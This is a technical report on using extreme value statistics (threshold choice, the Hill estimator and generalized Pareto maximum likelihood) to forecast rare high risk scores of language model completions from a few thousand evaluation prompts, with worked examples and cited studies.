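# Choosing a threshold and estimating tail shape from a few thousand model risk scores

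## What is estimated, and why so few scores count

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with events larger than any in the record. Hydrologists use it to plan for floods, insurers use it to plan for very large claims, and in the last few years researchers have begun to apply it to language models. Suppose an evaluator sends a model 2,000 prompts and gives each completion a risk score, which is higher for worse completions. After release, the model will answer a million prompts of the same kind, and the evaluator wants to know how high the highest score among those completions is likely to be.

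A gap of this size is common. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, put typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries and the traffic of deployed models at billions a day. The phrase "of the same kind" also matters, because extreme value methods extrapolate to more prompts from the same source. If users start sending different prompts after release, the extrapolation no longer applies.

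### Why the bulk of the scores is little help

Fitting a familiar curve, such as the normal distribution, to all 2,000 scores is an unreliable way to estimate the level that one score in a million exceeds, because distributions that are nearly identical in the bulk can have very different tails. For example, two models could both have scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, where the first model's scores follow a normal distribution and the second's follow a rescaled Student t distribution with five degrees of freedom. Their 95th percentiles are 1.64 and 1.56, so the second model looks slightly safer. But the level that one score in a million exceeds is 4.75 for the first model and 19.2 for the second.

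A curve fitted to all 2,000 scores will follow the bulk, because 1,900 of them lie below the 95th percentile. Jones and colleagues measured how this affects forecasts on real models. They used elicitation probabilities (the probability that one sampled answer to a query shows the unwanted behaviour) to forecast the largest value in a much bigger set of queries. A normal curve fitted to all the transformed probabilities gave a forecast that was too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for a straight line fitted to the ten highest. An unbiased method would be too low half the time, so the straight-line fit is also biased, but it tends to forecast too high, which does less harm when someone has to decide whether to release a model.

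### Threshold, excess and k

Sort the n scores from smallest to largest and write them X₍₁₎ ≤ X₍₂₎ ≤ … ≤ X₍ₙ₎. Statisticians call these the order statistics. A tail fit uses only the scores above some threshold u. Each such score is an exceedance, its excess is the score minus u, and k is the number of exceedances. Choosing u and choosing k are the same decision: an evaluator who wants the 100 largest scores sets u at the 101st largest, X₍ₙ₋ₖ₎. With 2,000 scores the usual percentiles leave this much to work with:

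| Threshold at the | Exceedances k |
|---|---|
| 90th percentile | 200 |
| 95th percentile | 100 |
| 99th percentile | 20 |
| 99.5th percentile | 10 |

*Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis* (Belzile and Davison, 2026) reviews more than 40 procedures for choosing a threshold and suggests about 20 exceedances, or scores above the threshold, as the practical minimum for a fit, whatever the size of the full sample. With 2,000 scores, a threshold at the 99th percentile leaves only 20. Jones and colleagues can fit the tail with ten because they assume its form in advance and estimate only the position and slope of a line.

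### The generalized Pareto distribution

The curve that goes through the excesses is the generalized Pareto distribution, or GPD. For a score X and an amount y above zero it has the form

Pr(X − u > y, given X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

and when ξ is zero the right-hand side becomes e^(−y/σ). The scale σ is in the same units as the score and fixes how spread out the excesses are. The shape ξ fixes how quickly the remaining probability runs out as y grows, and it is the harder of the two to estimate.

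If the distribution of excesses over a threshold settles into a stable form as the threshold rises, that form must be a generalized Pareto distribution (GPD), so excesses over a high threshold approximately follow one. Raising the threshold further can't change the shape of the limiting distribution, and the GPD meets this requirement because its excesses over a higher threshold follow another GPD with the same ξ.

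Pickands (1975), in *Statistical Inference Using Extreme Order Statistics*, based a method for the upper tail on a condition that holds for all common continuous distributions. The exceptions are mostly unusual distributions, such as one whose tail falls off like 1/log x. However, this justification for the approximation does not cover some real scoring schemes, such as a judge that gives whole marks from 1 to 10, because their scores are not continuous.

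The sign of ξ sorts tails into three kinds.

- When ξ is positive the tail follows a power law, and the largest observation can dwarf the rest. Insurance claims are the usual example. Smith and Weissman, in *Extreme Values*, a draft textbook, describe 15 years of claims by an oil company in which the largest of 393 claims made up 26% of the total and the ten largest 55%.
- When ξ is zero the tail is exponential: each further step of fixed length divides the remaining probability by the same factor. Waiting times between random, independent events behave this way. The normal distribution has ξ = 0 in the limit too, though its tail is thinner than an exponential one.
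- When ξ is negative the tail stops. No score can exceed u + σ/|ξ|. A point picked at random along a one-metre ruler has ξ = −1, the value for a uniform distribution.

How much this matters depends on how far the evaluator extrapolates. Solving the formula for the score that a fraction p of all prompts exceeds gives an excess of (σ/ξ)·[(k/(np))^ξ − 1], or σ·log(k/(np)) when ξ is zero. With n = 2,000 and k = 100, this works out as follows, in units of σ above the threshold:

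| Shape ξ | One prompt in 2,000 | One prompt in a million |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 3.0 | 4.4 |
| 0 | 4.6 | 10.8 |
| 0.2 | 7.6 | 38.5 |

The three shapes differ by a factor of about two and a half at the edge of the data, and by almost nine at one in a million. An error in ξ that is hard to detect in the evaluation can therefore make the forecast badly wrong.

### Too low or too high

The central difficulty is that the formula is an approximation that improves as u rises, while the number of scores above u falls. *Cross-validatory extreme value threshold selection and uncertainty* (Northrop, Attalides and Jonathan, 2015) describes this as a trade-off between bias and variance. A low threshold biases the estimate by including scores that do not yet follow the tail form, while a high threshold leaves so few scores that the estimate varies widely from one sample to the next.

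The bias can persist even in very large samples. The normal distribution, for example, has a limiting shape of zero. Belzile and Davison fitted the GPD to ten million simulated normal values above each of the 90th, 95th and 99th percentiles, far more data than any evaluation has, and obtained shapes of −0.123, −0.117 and −0.088. Sampling noise is negligible at that size. The excesses resemble a tail with an upper limit, even though the normal distribution has none, and the shape converges to zero too slowly for any practical sample to reveal it. The same fits still matched the true quantiles closely, down to tail probabilities of about one in 10,000. An estimate can therefore miss the limiting ξ and still be adequate for moderate extrapolation, which is one reason Belzile and Davison advise against judging a threshold by how well it recovers ξ.

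Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, ran a pilot that illustrates the variance at the same scale as the opening case. The open-weight model Qwen2.5-3B completed 2,000 prompts, and a classifier called Detoxify gave each completion a probability of being toxic. The threshold was the 95th percentile, so k was 100. The estimate of ξ was 0.69, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 1.00. With σ held fixed, the formula above gives a one-in-a-million excess of about 50σ at the lower end of that interval and about 50,000σ at the upper end.

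More data reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The estimate approaches the true shape as n grows only if k grows while k/n shrinks, so a fixed rule such as "always use the top 5%" cannot be right at every sample size. There is also usually no true threshold. Belzile and Davison point out that in most distributions the bulk changes into the tail gradually, so every choice of u is a compromise.

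### Shape depends on the scale of the score

The upper end of the interval in Zhou's pilot is also impossible, because a probability cannot exceed 1. This is related to the scale on which the fit was made, which affects every statement about ξ.

Suppose the logarithm of a positive score X has an exponential tail, so that above log u the excess of log X is exponential with mean γ. The probability that log X exceeds log u by more than t is then e^(−t/γ). Setting t = log(x/u) turns this into a statement about X itself:

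Pr(X > x, given X > u) = (x/u)^(−1/γ)

This is a power law. Writing x as u + y gives (1 + y/u)^(−1/γ), which is the GPD with ξ = γ and σ = γu. The same scores have shape γ on the original scale and shape 0 after taking logs. If γ is 0.5, doubling the level on the original scale cuts the probability of exceeding it to a quarter, which is a heavy tail, while the log scores have an exponential tail, which is not heavy. Taking logs preserves the order of the scores, so the top 100 prompts are the same on both scales.

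Milder transformations, such as squaring, can also change the estimated shape. Wadsworth, Tawn and Jonathan (2010), in *Accounting for choice of measurement scale in extreme value modeling*, analysed weekly maxima of wave height in the North Sea. Engineers care about both the height and the drag force on a platform, which is proportional to the height squared. The estimated shape was −0.12 for the height and +0.11 for its square, and neither 95% interval included zero. Only the first analysis implied an upper limit on wave height. The height expected to be exceeded once in a century was 14.66 metres in the first analysis and 16.27 metres in the second, after converting back from squared height.

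This disagreement should not arise in the limit. Wadsworth and colleagues prove that raising a positive score to a positive power leaves the limiting shape unchanged if ξ is zero or negative, and multiplies ξ by that power if the tail is a power law. Squaring therefore cannot turn an exponential tail into a power law, although exponentiating can, as the derivation above shows. But real samples never reach the limit, and even squaring changes the estimate at finite thresholds.

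Risk scores for language models are often probabilities. The natural alternative scale for a probability p is the logit, log(p/(1−p)), which maps the interval from 0 to 1 onto the whole real line. When p is small, the logit is almost equal to log p, so an exponential tail in the logits, with mean excess γ, looks like a power law in the probabilities, with ξ near γ. When p is close to 1, 1 − p is approximately e^(−logit), so the same exponential tail has a negative shape, −γ, in the probabilities. The same scores can therefore look light-tailed in logits, heavy-tailed in probabilities at a moderate threshold, and bounded in probabilities at a high one.

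Zhou's larger runs, with 30,000 prompts for each of four models, follow this pattern. On the probability scale, with the threshold at the 95th percentile, the estimates of ξ were between 0.9 and 1.2. At the 99th percentile, the estimate for Mistral-Nemo was −1.01 on the probability scale and −0.18 on the logit scale, from the same completions. Zhou attributes the heavy-tailed estimates to the ceiling at 1. For the lower threshold, the algebra suggests a simpler cause. The worst tenth of completions in the Qwen pilot had an average toxicity of only about 0.02, far below the ceiling, where probabilities behave like exponentiated logits. Under either explanation, a claim that a model has a heavy tail is incomplete without the scale, and a positive ξ fitted to probabilities cannot hold all the way up to 1.

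### What kinds of evidence there are

Theorems establish how an estimator's error behaves as the sample size grows, for tails of an assumed form, but they don't establish whether 2,000 scores is enough for those results to apply. A graph of the estimate against the threshold, made from the evaluator's own sample, can reveal a bad fit, but two people can read the same graph and pick different thresholds.

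Researchers can test the rules by simulation, where the right answer is known. They draw samples from a chosen distribution and count how often each rule lands near the truth. The results are only as relevant as the distributions tested. Belzile and Davison warn against distributions that switch abruptly from bulk to tail, since real data seldom do. They also run the rules on 3,311 summer rainfall totals from Padova, a real record close to the size of a model evaluation. Such a record can show how much the rules disagree, but not which one is right, because the true answer is unknown.

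Scores measured on language models show which tail shapes occur in practice and whether the GPD fits the scores at all, but as with the rainfall record, the true tail is unknown. Held-out forecasts come closest to the evaluator's question, because they fit the tail on a small set of queries and check the predicted worst value against a larger set. Jones and colleagues did this for deployments up to about a thousand times the size of the evaluation. Going from 2,000 prompts to a million is a factor of 500, within that ratio, but the largest set on which they checked a worst-query forecast had 90,000 queries.

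## Theory of the Hill estimator: how bias and variance set the number of scores

The Hill estimator is the most common estimator of a positive ξ, and its error follows a formula simple enough to solve for the best number of scores to use. That number is often a few dozen out of 2,000, but it depends on how quickly the tail approaches its limiting form, which is hard to estimate from a sample of that size.

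The Hill estimator assumes a power-law tail, which suits scores such as toxicity probabilities at a moderate threshold. Its estimate of ξ is always positive, even if the true tail is exponential or has an upper limit, where ξ is zero or negative.

### The formula

Hill proposed the estimator in 1975. It divides each of the k largest scores by the next largest score below them, takes logarithms, and averages:

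Hₖ = (1/k) · Σ log(X₍ₙ₋ᵢ₊₁₎ / X₍ₙ₋ₖ₎), summed over i = 1, …, k

Suppose the six highest scores in an evaluation are 20, 12, 9, 7, 6 and 5, and k is 5. The natural logs of the ratios of the first five scores to the sixth are 1.39, 0.88, 0.59, 0.34 and 0.18. Their average, 0.67, is the estimate of ξ.

This average is also the maximum likelihood estimate, the value of ξ that makes the observed scores most probable. As in the earlier derivation, the log-excess z = log(X/u) of an exact power law is exponential with mean ξ, so its density is (1/ξ)·e^(−z/ξ). The log-likelihood of k independent log-excesses is therefore

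−k·log ξ − (z₁ + … + zₖ)/ξ

The derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to ξ is −k/ξ + (z₁ + … + zₖ)/ξ², which equals zero when ξ is the average of the z's. Putting the threshold at the (k+1)th largest score gives Hill's formula.

Boucheron and Thomas (2015), in *Tail index estimation, concentration and adaptivity*, use a second way of writing the estimator that makes its variance easy to find. Take the gap between the log of the i-th largest score and the log of the next one down, and multiply it by i. For an exact power law, the k products are independent exponential variables with mean ξ, and the Hill estimator is their average. Its variance is then exactly ξ²/k, at any sample size. The standard error is 10% of ξ with 100 scores and 22% with 20. (Maximum likelihood for the GPD, the subject of the next section, has a larger variance for the same k.)

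Errors of this size matter because extrapolation magnifies them. Weissman's 1978 formula, which Belzile and Davison give alongside Hill's, estimates the level that a fraction p of all prompts exceeds as X₍ₙ₋ₖ₎ · (k/(np))^Hₖ. With n = 2,000, k = 100 and p equal to one in a million, k/(np) is 50,000, so raising Hₖ from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the estimated level from 224 to about 660 times the threshold.

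### What the convergence theorem leaves open

Mason proved in 1982 that the Hill estimate converges to the true ξ if k grows without limit while k/n shrinks to zero. *On Tail Index Estimation based on Multivariate Data*, a 2014 paper that extends Hill's method to several variables, reviews this and later results, including a stronger form of convergence when k grows faster than log log n. At a fixed sample size, Mason's condition does not rule out any value of k. With n = 2,000, for example, the rules k = √n and k = n^0.9 both satisfy it, but the first gives 45 scores and the second gives 935.

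Without further assumptions, no theorem can establish how close the estimate is at a given n. *Large and Moderate Deviations for Conservative Tail-Index Estimation* (Gösgens, van Parys and Zwart, 2026) shows why with a construction that keeps any tail unchanged up to the level that one score in t₀ exceeds, then replaces everything beyond that level with a power law of any shape. The probability that a sample of n scores contains any from the replaced part is at most n/t₀. If the tail changes at the one-in-200,000 level, an evaluation with 2,000 prompts has at least a 99% chance of containing no scores from beyond that level, while a deployment with a million prompts would produce about five.

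Every useful statement about the error therefore assumes that the tail approaches its limiting form at some regular speed.

### Distance from the limiting form

U(t) is the level that one score in t exceeds, so U(20) is the 95th percentile. The plot of log U(t) against log t is a straight line with slope ξ for an exact power law, but for most power-law tails it is a curve whose slope approaches ξ only as t grows. A(t) is the slope at t minus ξ, so it measures how far the tail is from its limiting form at the one-in-t level.

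The second-order parameter ρ determines how fast A(t) shrinks. When t doubles, A(t) is multiplied by roughly 2^ρ. Going ten times further into the tail therefore divides A(t) by about 10 if ρ is −1, 3.2 if ρ is −1/2, and 1.8 if ρ is −1/4. When ρ is zero, A(t) shrinks more slowly than any power of t.

Boucheron and Thomas show that the bias of the Hill estimator is the average of these distances, A(tv), over the exceedances. The threshold is at t = n/k, and an exceedance lies v times further out, where v has density 1/v² for v above 1. If A(tv) = A(t)·v^ρ, the average is A(t) times the integral of v^(ρ−2) from 1 to infinity. That integral is 1/(1−ρ), so the bias is A(n/k)/(1−ρ). This is smaller than A(n/k) because the exceedances lie beyond the threshold, where the tail is closer to its limit.

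By the corresponding limit theorem, if k grows so that √k·A(n/k) approaches a number λ, then √k·(Hₖ − ξ) approaches a normal distribution with mean λ/(1−ρ) and variance ξ². The usual 95% interval, Hₖ ± 1.96·Hₖ/√k, accounts for the variance but not the bias.

### Solving for the best k

The mean squared error is the variance plus the square of the bias:

ξ²/k + A(n/k)²/(1−ρ)²

To minimise this, one needs a form for A. The standard choice is A(t) = ξβt^ρ, where β is a constant that sets the size of the distance and its sign. This is the convention that Gösgens and colleagues use, with 1/α in place of ξ. Belzile and Davison print A(t) = βt^ρ, without the ξ, but their formula for the best k agrees with the version that includes it. Substituting A and dividing by ξ² gives

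1/k + β²·(k/n)^(−2ρ)/(1−ρ)²

The first term falls as k rises and the second grows. Setting the derivative with respect to k to zero gives

1/k² = −2ρ·β²·k^(−2ρ−1)·n^(2ρ)/(1−ρ)²

and collecting the powers of k on one side gives the best value:

k = [(1−ρ)²·n^(−2ρ) / (−2ρβ²)]^(1/(1−2ρ))

The table applies the formula to β = 1. Noise, bias and RMSE are in multiples of ξ, so an RMSE of 0.17 means the estimate is typically off by 17% of the true shape.

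| ρ | Best k, n = 2,000 | Noise | Bias | RMSE | Best k, n = 10,000 | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 200 | 0.071 | 0.05 | 0.087 | 585 | 0.051 |
| −1/2 | 67 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 150 | 0.12 |
| −1/4 | 27 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 46 | 0.26 |

When the tail approaches a power law quickly, an evaluator with 2,000 scores can use the largest 200 and expect an error of about 9%. When it approaches slowly, the best choice is the largest 27, with an error of 33%, most of it bias. Other values of k don't reduce this error, as the next table shows for the same n and β.

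| k | Noise | Bias, ρ = −1 | RMSE, ρ = −1 | Bias, ρ = −1/4 | RMSE, ρ = −1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.003 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.013 | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| 200 | 0.071 | 0.05 | 0.087 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

With ρ = −1/4, the error is never below a third of ξ. At k = 200, the usual 95% interval in a typical sample would run from about 1.25ξ to 1.65ξ and exclude the true value. A narrow interval from a large k is therefore weak evidence that the estimate is right.

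If scores follow a GPD that starts at zero, then U(t) = (σ/ξ)·(t^ξ − 1), and the slope of log U against log t is ξ/(1 − t^(−ξ)), or approximately ξ + ξt^(−ξ). This is the form above with β = 1 and ρ = −ξ. The three rows of the first table therefore describe GPD scores with shapes 1, 1/2 and 1/4, and among these the lighter tails are harder for Hill's method. The approximation drops some smaller terms, which makes the figures for slow tails somewhat optimistic. With shape 1/4 and k = 27, for example, the exact bias is about 0.38ξ rather than 0.27ξ.

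Student t distributions behave similarly. Boucheron and Thomas note that with ν degrees of freedom, ξ is 1/ν and ρ is −2/ν. For 2,000 scores, the Hall and Welsh formula they quote gives an optimal k of about 240 with one degree of freedom and about 26 with five. The distribution with five degrees of freedom is the one this report compared with the normal in its opening.

The Hill estimator's error falls slowly as the number of prompts n grows. The best k grows in proportion to n^(−2ρ/(1−2ρ)), and the RMSE at that k shrinks in proportion to n^(ρ/(1−2ρ)). To halve the error, an evaluator needs 8 times as many prompts if ρ is −1, 16 times as many if ρ is −1/2, and 64 times as many if ρ is −1/4. In simulations, *Regression estimator for the tail index* (Németh and Zempléni, 2018) found that some distributions needed more than 10,000 observations for a reasonably accurate Hill estimate, even with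 established methods for choosing k.

### Errors on the dangerous side

Mean squared error penalizes overestimates and underestimates of ξ equally, but their consequences differ in a risk forecast, because an underestimate makes very high scores look rarer than they are. The bias has the same sign as β, so a positive β raises the estimate and makes the forecast too cautious. Gösgens and colleagues point out that when β is negative and the bias is large compared with the noise, the estimated tail will almost certainly be too light.

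Gösgens and colleagues propose dividing the Hill estimate by 1 − θ, where θ is a safety margin between 0 and 1. For an exact power law, the probability that the adjusted estimate is still too low is at most e^(−k·f(θ)), where f(θ) = −θ − log(1−θ). With θ = 0.2, this bound is about 10% for k = 100 and 1% for k = 200, but the adjusted estimate is on average 25% too high. They prove that, in the limit, no estimator that uses the same k scores and is unaffected by a change of units can give the same protection against underestimation with less bias.

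This margin covers sampling noise, but it may be too small to cover bias. If ρ is −1/4 and β is −1, the average Hill estimate at k = 200 is about 0.55ξ. Dividing by 0.8 raises it only to 0.69ξ. Gösgens and colleagues take k as given and leave how to choose it to future work.

### Why a few thousand scores say little about ρ

An evaluator could solve for k directly if ρ and β were known, but they are hard to estimate from the same scores. The information about ρ lies in the bias of the Hill estimator, and at the best k that bias is about as large as the noise. It is 0.7 standard errors when ρ is −1, 1 when ρ is −1/2, and 1.4 when ρ is −1/4. A bias of one standard error is hard to detect, and even harder to measure at several thresholds to see how fast it shrinks. The section on automatic threshold rules covers procedures that put estimates of ρ and β into the formula or use resampling.

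The bias shows clearly only when k is much larger than it should be for estimating ξ. *Bias-Corrected Peaks-Over-Threshold Estimation of the CVaR* (2021) notes that estimators of ρ usually use far more of the largest scores than the tail fit does. These estimators converge only if the bias at that larger k becomes very large relative to the noise, and they have a bias and a tuning parameter of their own. *Adapting the Hill estimator to distributed inference* (2021) proves a matching result for data spread over several machines, where the error in the estimate of ρ shrinks only in inverse proportion to the Hill bias measured in standard errors. The proof also needs a third-order condition, an assumption about how quickly A approaches its limiting form. With 2,000 scores, a k large enough to reveal the bias may include so much of the bulk that a single power of t no longer describes A.

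An example shows how little the sample reveals. Suppose one tail has ξ = 0.50, ρ = −1 and β = 1, and another has ξ = 0.442, ρ = −1/4 and β = 0.46. With n = 2,000, the average Hill estimates from the two tails are as follows.

| k | First tail | Second tail | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.05 |
| 200 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.04 |
| 400 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.03 |

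No test on these estimates could reliably tell the two tails apart, even though their one-in-a-million levels are about 229 and 171 times the 95th percentile. The first level is only about a third higher because the second tail, though lighter in the limit, has a slope well above its limiting value over much of the range between the 95th percentile and these levels.

*Generalized Rényi statistics* (2024) calls the second-order condition a rather strict assumption that nobody can verify in practice. Belzile and Davison similarly describe A as useful in theoretical work but extremely difficult to estimate and apparently impossible to exploit in data analysis. An evaluator who doesn't know ρ can't tell which row of the tables above applies, so the tables show only what could happen.

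### The price of not knowing ρ

In 1998, Drees and Kaufmann introduced a rule that chooses k without estimating ρ, by comparing Hill estimates with one another. An estimate from the i largest scores has a standard error of about ξ/√i. The rule increases k until the current estimate differs from some earlier one by more than this noise can explain, which is a sign that bias has set in.

Ordinary sampling fluctuation will trigger the rule too early unless the tolerance accounts for the number of comparisons. The largest standardised fluctuation grows in proportion to √(log log n), so the tolerance must grow at least that fast. Boucheron and Thomas note that with a smaller tolerance, the rule would usually stop at a small k even for an exact power law, where using every score would be best.

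Drees and Kaufmann then estimated ρ from the stopping points to approximate the optimal k. Boucheron and Thomas use a version of the stopping rule on its own. In their illustration, the rule picks the largest k for which Hₖ differs from every earlier Hᵢ, starting at i = 30, by no more than r·Hᵢ/√i, where r = √(2.1·log log n). For n = 2,000, r is 2.06. If the estimate from the top 30 scores is 0.50, the estimate at the chosen k must be between 0.31 and 0.69. If the estimate from the top 100 is also 0.50, the range for any larger k narrows to between 0.40 and 0.60.

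The theory measures how much accuracy this costs. Carpentier and Kim proved a lower bound, which Boucheron and Thomas restate with a simpler proof. Suppose |A(t)| is at most a constant times t^ρ, with ρ unknown. For every estimator there is then some tail of this kind on which the error is at least of order

(log log n / n)^(−ρ/(1−2ρ))

If ρ is known, the best achievable order is the same expression without the log log n. Not knowing ρ therefore multiplies the best order by (log log n)^(−ρ/(1−2ρ)). Boucheron and Thomas prove that their rule achieves the lower bound up to a constant, so no rule can achieve a better order without knowing ρ. At n = 2,000 this factor is 1.27 for ρ = −1, 1.19 for ρ = −1/2 and about 1.13 for ρ = −1/4.

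These results concern rates of convergence, and their constants are far from practical, so they do not guarantee that error will rise by only 13% to 27% in a sample of a few thousand scores. With the largest constants that Boucheron and Thomas allow, the upper bound on the error at n = 2,000 is more than 18 times ξ, even in the most favourable case. The lower bound is too small to be informative, at only about 0.001ξ for ρ = −1. The tolerance in their theorem is also much wider than in their illustration, so the theorem does not cover the rule as they drew it.

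The theorems justify comparing estimates at different k, and they show that nothing can perfectly substitute for knowing ρ. Simulation is needed to find out whether a particular rule works with 2,000 scores. Drees and Kaufmann's full procedure, for example, has theoretical support, but it usually failed to return a result when Belzile and Davison ran it with its default settings.

### Adding a constant to every score

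Multiplying every score by 10 leaves the Hill estimate unchanged, because the factor cancels in each ratio. Adding a constant to every score changes the estimate, even though the ranking of the prompts and the gaps between their scores stay the same. In the earlier example, the scores 20, 12, 9, 7 and 6 above a threshold of 5 gave an estimate of 0.67. Adding 5 to the scores and the threshold lowers the estimate to 0.41, and adding 100 instead lowers it to 0.05.

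This is a practical problem for model evaluations because the zero point of a risk score is often arbitrary. One grader may score from 0 to 100 and another from 1 to 101, and the output of a reward model (a model trained to rate completions) may have no natural zero. The estimator also requires a positive threshold, so it cannot work on logits when the threshold is negative.

Adding a constant c to every score doesn't change ξ, because the constant becomes negligible next to very large scores. At finite thresholds, however, it affects the estimate through ρ. If U(t) = t^ξ is an exact power law, adding c changes the slope of log U against log t from ξ to ξt^ξ/(t^ξ + c), or roughly ξ − ξc·t^(−ξ). A tail that had no bias at any threshold now has bias with ρ = −ξ and β = −c.

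Adding a constant to every score can also remove bias. If the scores follow a generalized Pareto distribution (GPD) that starts at zero, adding σ/ξ to each one makes them follow an exact power law. With ξ = 1/4 and n = 2,000, the best k is 27 or fewer for the original scores and essentially all 2,000 for the shifted scores. Choosing the right constant requires knowing σ and ξ, but fitting the GPD to the excesses avoids this problem because an excess does not depend on where zero is.

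Some statisticians have instead modified Hill's method so that adding a constant to every score does not change the estimate. *A class of unbiased location invariant Hill-type estimators for heavy tailed distributions* (2008) studies a family of such estimators. They require choosing two numbers, k and a smaller k₀, and their variance depends on k₀. When the bias comes mainly from the gap between k₀ and k, the best k₀ grows only as k^(2ξ/(2ξ+1)). With ξ = 0.5, that is the square root of k, so a k of 400 would leave on the order of 20 scores to average, depending on the constants.

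### Wrongly graded top scores

The other weakness is sensitivity to errors in the data. An automated grader may give a harmless completion a very high score, and the fewer scores in the fit, the more each one affects the estimate. Because the estimator takes logs, a modest error changes the estimate only a little. Doubling the largest of 20 scores adds log(2)/20, or 0.035, which is small next to the standard error of 0.11 when ξ is 0.5. A large error matters more: on a probability scale, a grader that returns 0.9 when the correct score is 0.02 inflates the score 45-fold, which adds 0.19 to the estimate.

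Deleting the suspect scores and applying Hill's formula to the rest biases the estimate downwards, because the deleted scores were the largest. For an exact power law with k = 20, deleting the top score lowers the estimate by 14% of ξ on average. Deleting the top five of 100 lowers it by 15%.

Bhattacharya, Kallitsis and Stoev (2018), in *Data-adaptive trimming of the Hill estimator and detection of outliers*, derive a correction. Write z₁ ≥ z₂ ≥ … ≥ zₖ for the log-excesses and let j be the number of top scores to remove. The trimmed Hill estimator is

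(j·zⱼ₊₁ + zⱼ₊₁ + zⱼ₊₂ + … + zₖ) / (k − j)

For each removed score, the formula uses only the fact that the score is at least as large as the largest one remaining. It counts that remaining score j extra times in the sum, but divides only by the number of scores whose values it uses. This is the maximum likelihood estimate that statisticians use for lifetimes when a trial ends before the last few failures.

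In the running example, trimming the score of 20 gives an estimate of (0.88 + 0.88 + 0.59 + 0.34 + 0.18)/4, or 0.71. The ordinary Hill estimate from all five scores is 0.67, and simply deleting the 20 gives 0.50. If the grader had recorded 200 instead of 20, the ordinary estimate would have risen to 1.13, while the trimmed estimate would have stayed at 0.71.

This protection adds little variance. For an exact power law, the variance is ξ²/(k − j), so trimming one score out of 20 raises the standard error by less than 3%. Bhattacharya and colleagues prove that, in this case, no unbiased estimator that ignores the top j scores can have much lower variance. For more general tails, they show that the trimmed estimator still converges at the best possible rate, as long as j is small compared with k.

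They also give a procedure for choosing j. It starts with nearly all the scores removed and adds them back one at a time, from the smallest up. At each step it tests whether the new score is plausible given those below it, and it stops at the first one that fails. Corrupted scores at the top cannot affect the earlier tests, because those tests use only lower scores. On the Condroz data set, the procedure found six outliers, the same number as earlier work.

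Simulations in an earlier version of the paper, Bhattacharya, Kallitsis and Stoev (2017), *Trimming the Hill estimator*, show that the benefit of trimming depends heavily on the size of the corruption. They drew 500 values from an exact power law with ξ = 1, then corrupted the ten largest by raising each one's distance above the eleventh largest to a power. With a power of 1.2, the ordinary Hill estimator had almost the same mean squared error as the trimmed one with j chosen automatically. Its error was three times that of the trimmed estimator with a power of 1.5, and 46 times with a power of 5.

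For other distributions they report far larger ratios, which are harder to interpret. With a Student t distribution, the ratio was about 80 when they doubled the ten distances and about 87 when they multiplied them by 100. Because the ratio hardly changed with the size of the corruption, it probably has some other cause, such as the k at which they ran the ordinary estimator.

Trimming risk scores needs some care because the tests flag any score too extreme for the fitted power law, whether the grader made a mistake or the model did something unusually harmful. With 20 or even 100 exceedances, an evaluator can read the completions and remove only the scores that are wrong.

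## Theory of maximum likelihood for the generalized Pareto distribution

Maximum likelihood for the GPD estimates the shape ξ and the scale σ together from the excesses over a threshold. Unlike the Hill estimator, it allows ξ to be zero or negative as well as positive, and adding a constant to every score does not change the estimate. However, its estimates are much noisier than Hill's. With 50 exceedances from an exponential tail, the standard error of ξ is 0.14, and an error of that size can double or halve a one-in-a-million forecast.

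### Maximising the likelihood

Differentiating the GPD formula gives the density of an excess y:

(1/σ) · (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ − 1)

The log-likelihood of k independent excesses is therefore

−k·log σ − (1 + 1/ξ) · Σ log(1 + ξyᵢ/σ)

When ξ is zero, the log-likelihood becomes −k·log σ − Σyᵢ/σ, and the σ that maximizes it is the average excess. When ξ is unknown, no formula gives the maximum, so it has to be found by numerical search.

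In 1993 Grimshaw reduced the search from two unknowns to one, with a substitution that Belzile and Davison credit to R. L. Smith. Write b for ξ/σ. If b is fixed, the same calculation that led to Hill's formula gives the best ξ as an average of logs:

ξ(b) = (1/k) · Σ log(1 + b·yᵢ)

The scale is then ξ(b)/b, and the log-likelihood depends on b alone:

−k · [log(ξ(b)/b) + ξ(b) + 1]

The computer evaluates this expression over a range of b and selects the value that maximizes it. Hill's estimator is the special case b = 1/u, because 1 + y/u is the ratio of the score to the threshold.

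With the threshold at 5, the six scores from the Hill example give excesses of 15, 7, 4, 2 and 1. The log-likelihood has a peak at b = −0.047, which gives ξ = −0.39 and σ = 8.4, so the fitted tail stops at a score of about 26. Hill's formula gave ξ = 0.67 for the same scores, which is a heavy power law. The two fits are hard to tell apart by likelihood, because the log-likelihood at Hill's values is only 0.77 below the peak, and a 95% interval normally includes everything within 1.92 of it.

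Drees, Ferreira and de Haan (2004), in *On maximum likelihood estimation of the extreme value index*, note that ξ = 0 solves the likelihood equations only if half the average squared excess equals the square of the average excess. This means that the standard deviation of the excesses equals their mean, as it does for an exponential distribution. In the example the standard deviation is 5.0 and the mean is 5.8, so the excesses are less spread out than exponential ones and the estimate is negative.

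### Negative shapes

When ξ is negative, the excesses have an upper limit of σ/|ξ|, which depends on the parameters. The likelihood is zero if this limit is below the largest observed excess, so the search must keep b = ξ/σ above −1 divided by that excess.

The likelihood becomes infinite at that boundary, where the upper limit equals the largest score, because the GPD density rises to infinity at its upper limit when ξ is below −1. In the five-excess example, the log-likelihood at b = −0.065, where ξ is −0.96, is already slightly higher than at the peak. A program that looks for the highest value anywhere will therefore return a meaningless answer, so in practice "the maximum likelihood estimate" means a peak away from the boundary. Drees and colleagues search only where ξ is above −1/2.

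They stop at −1/2 because the usual normal approximation requires the slope of the log-likelihood for a single excess to have finite variance, which holds only when ξ > −1/2. According to *On the maximum likelihood estimator for the Generalized Extreme-Value distribution* (2016), which studies the closely related distribution of maxima, earlier results suggest that for ξ between −1 and −1/2 the estimate has a different limiting distribution and converges at a rate that depends on ξ.

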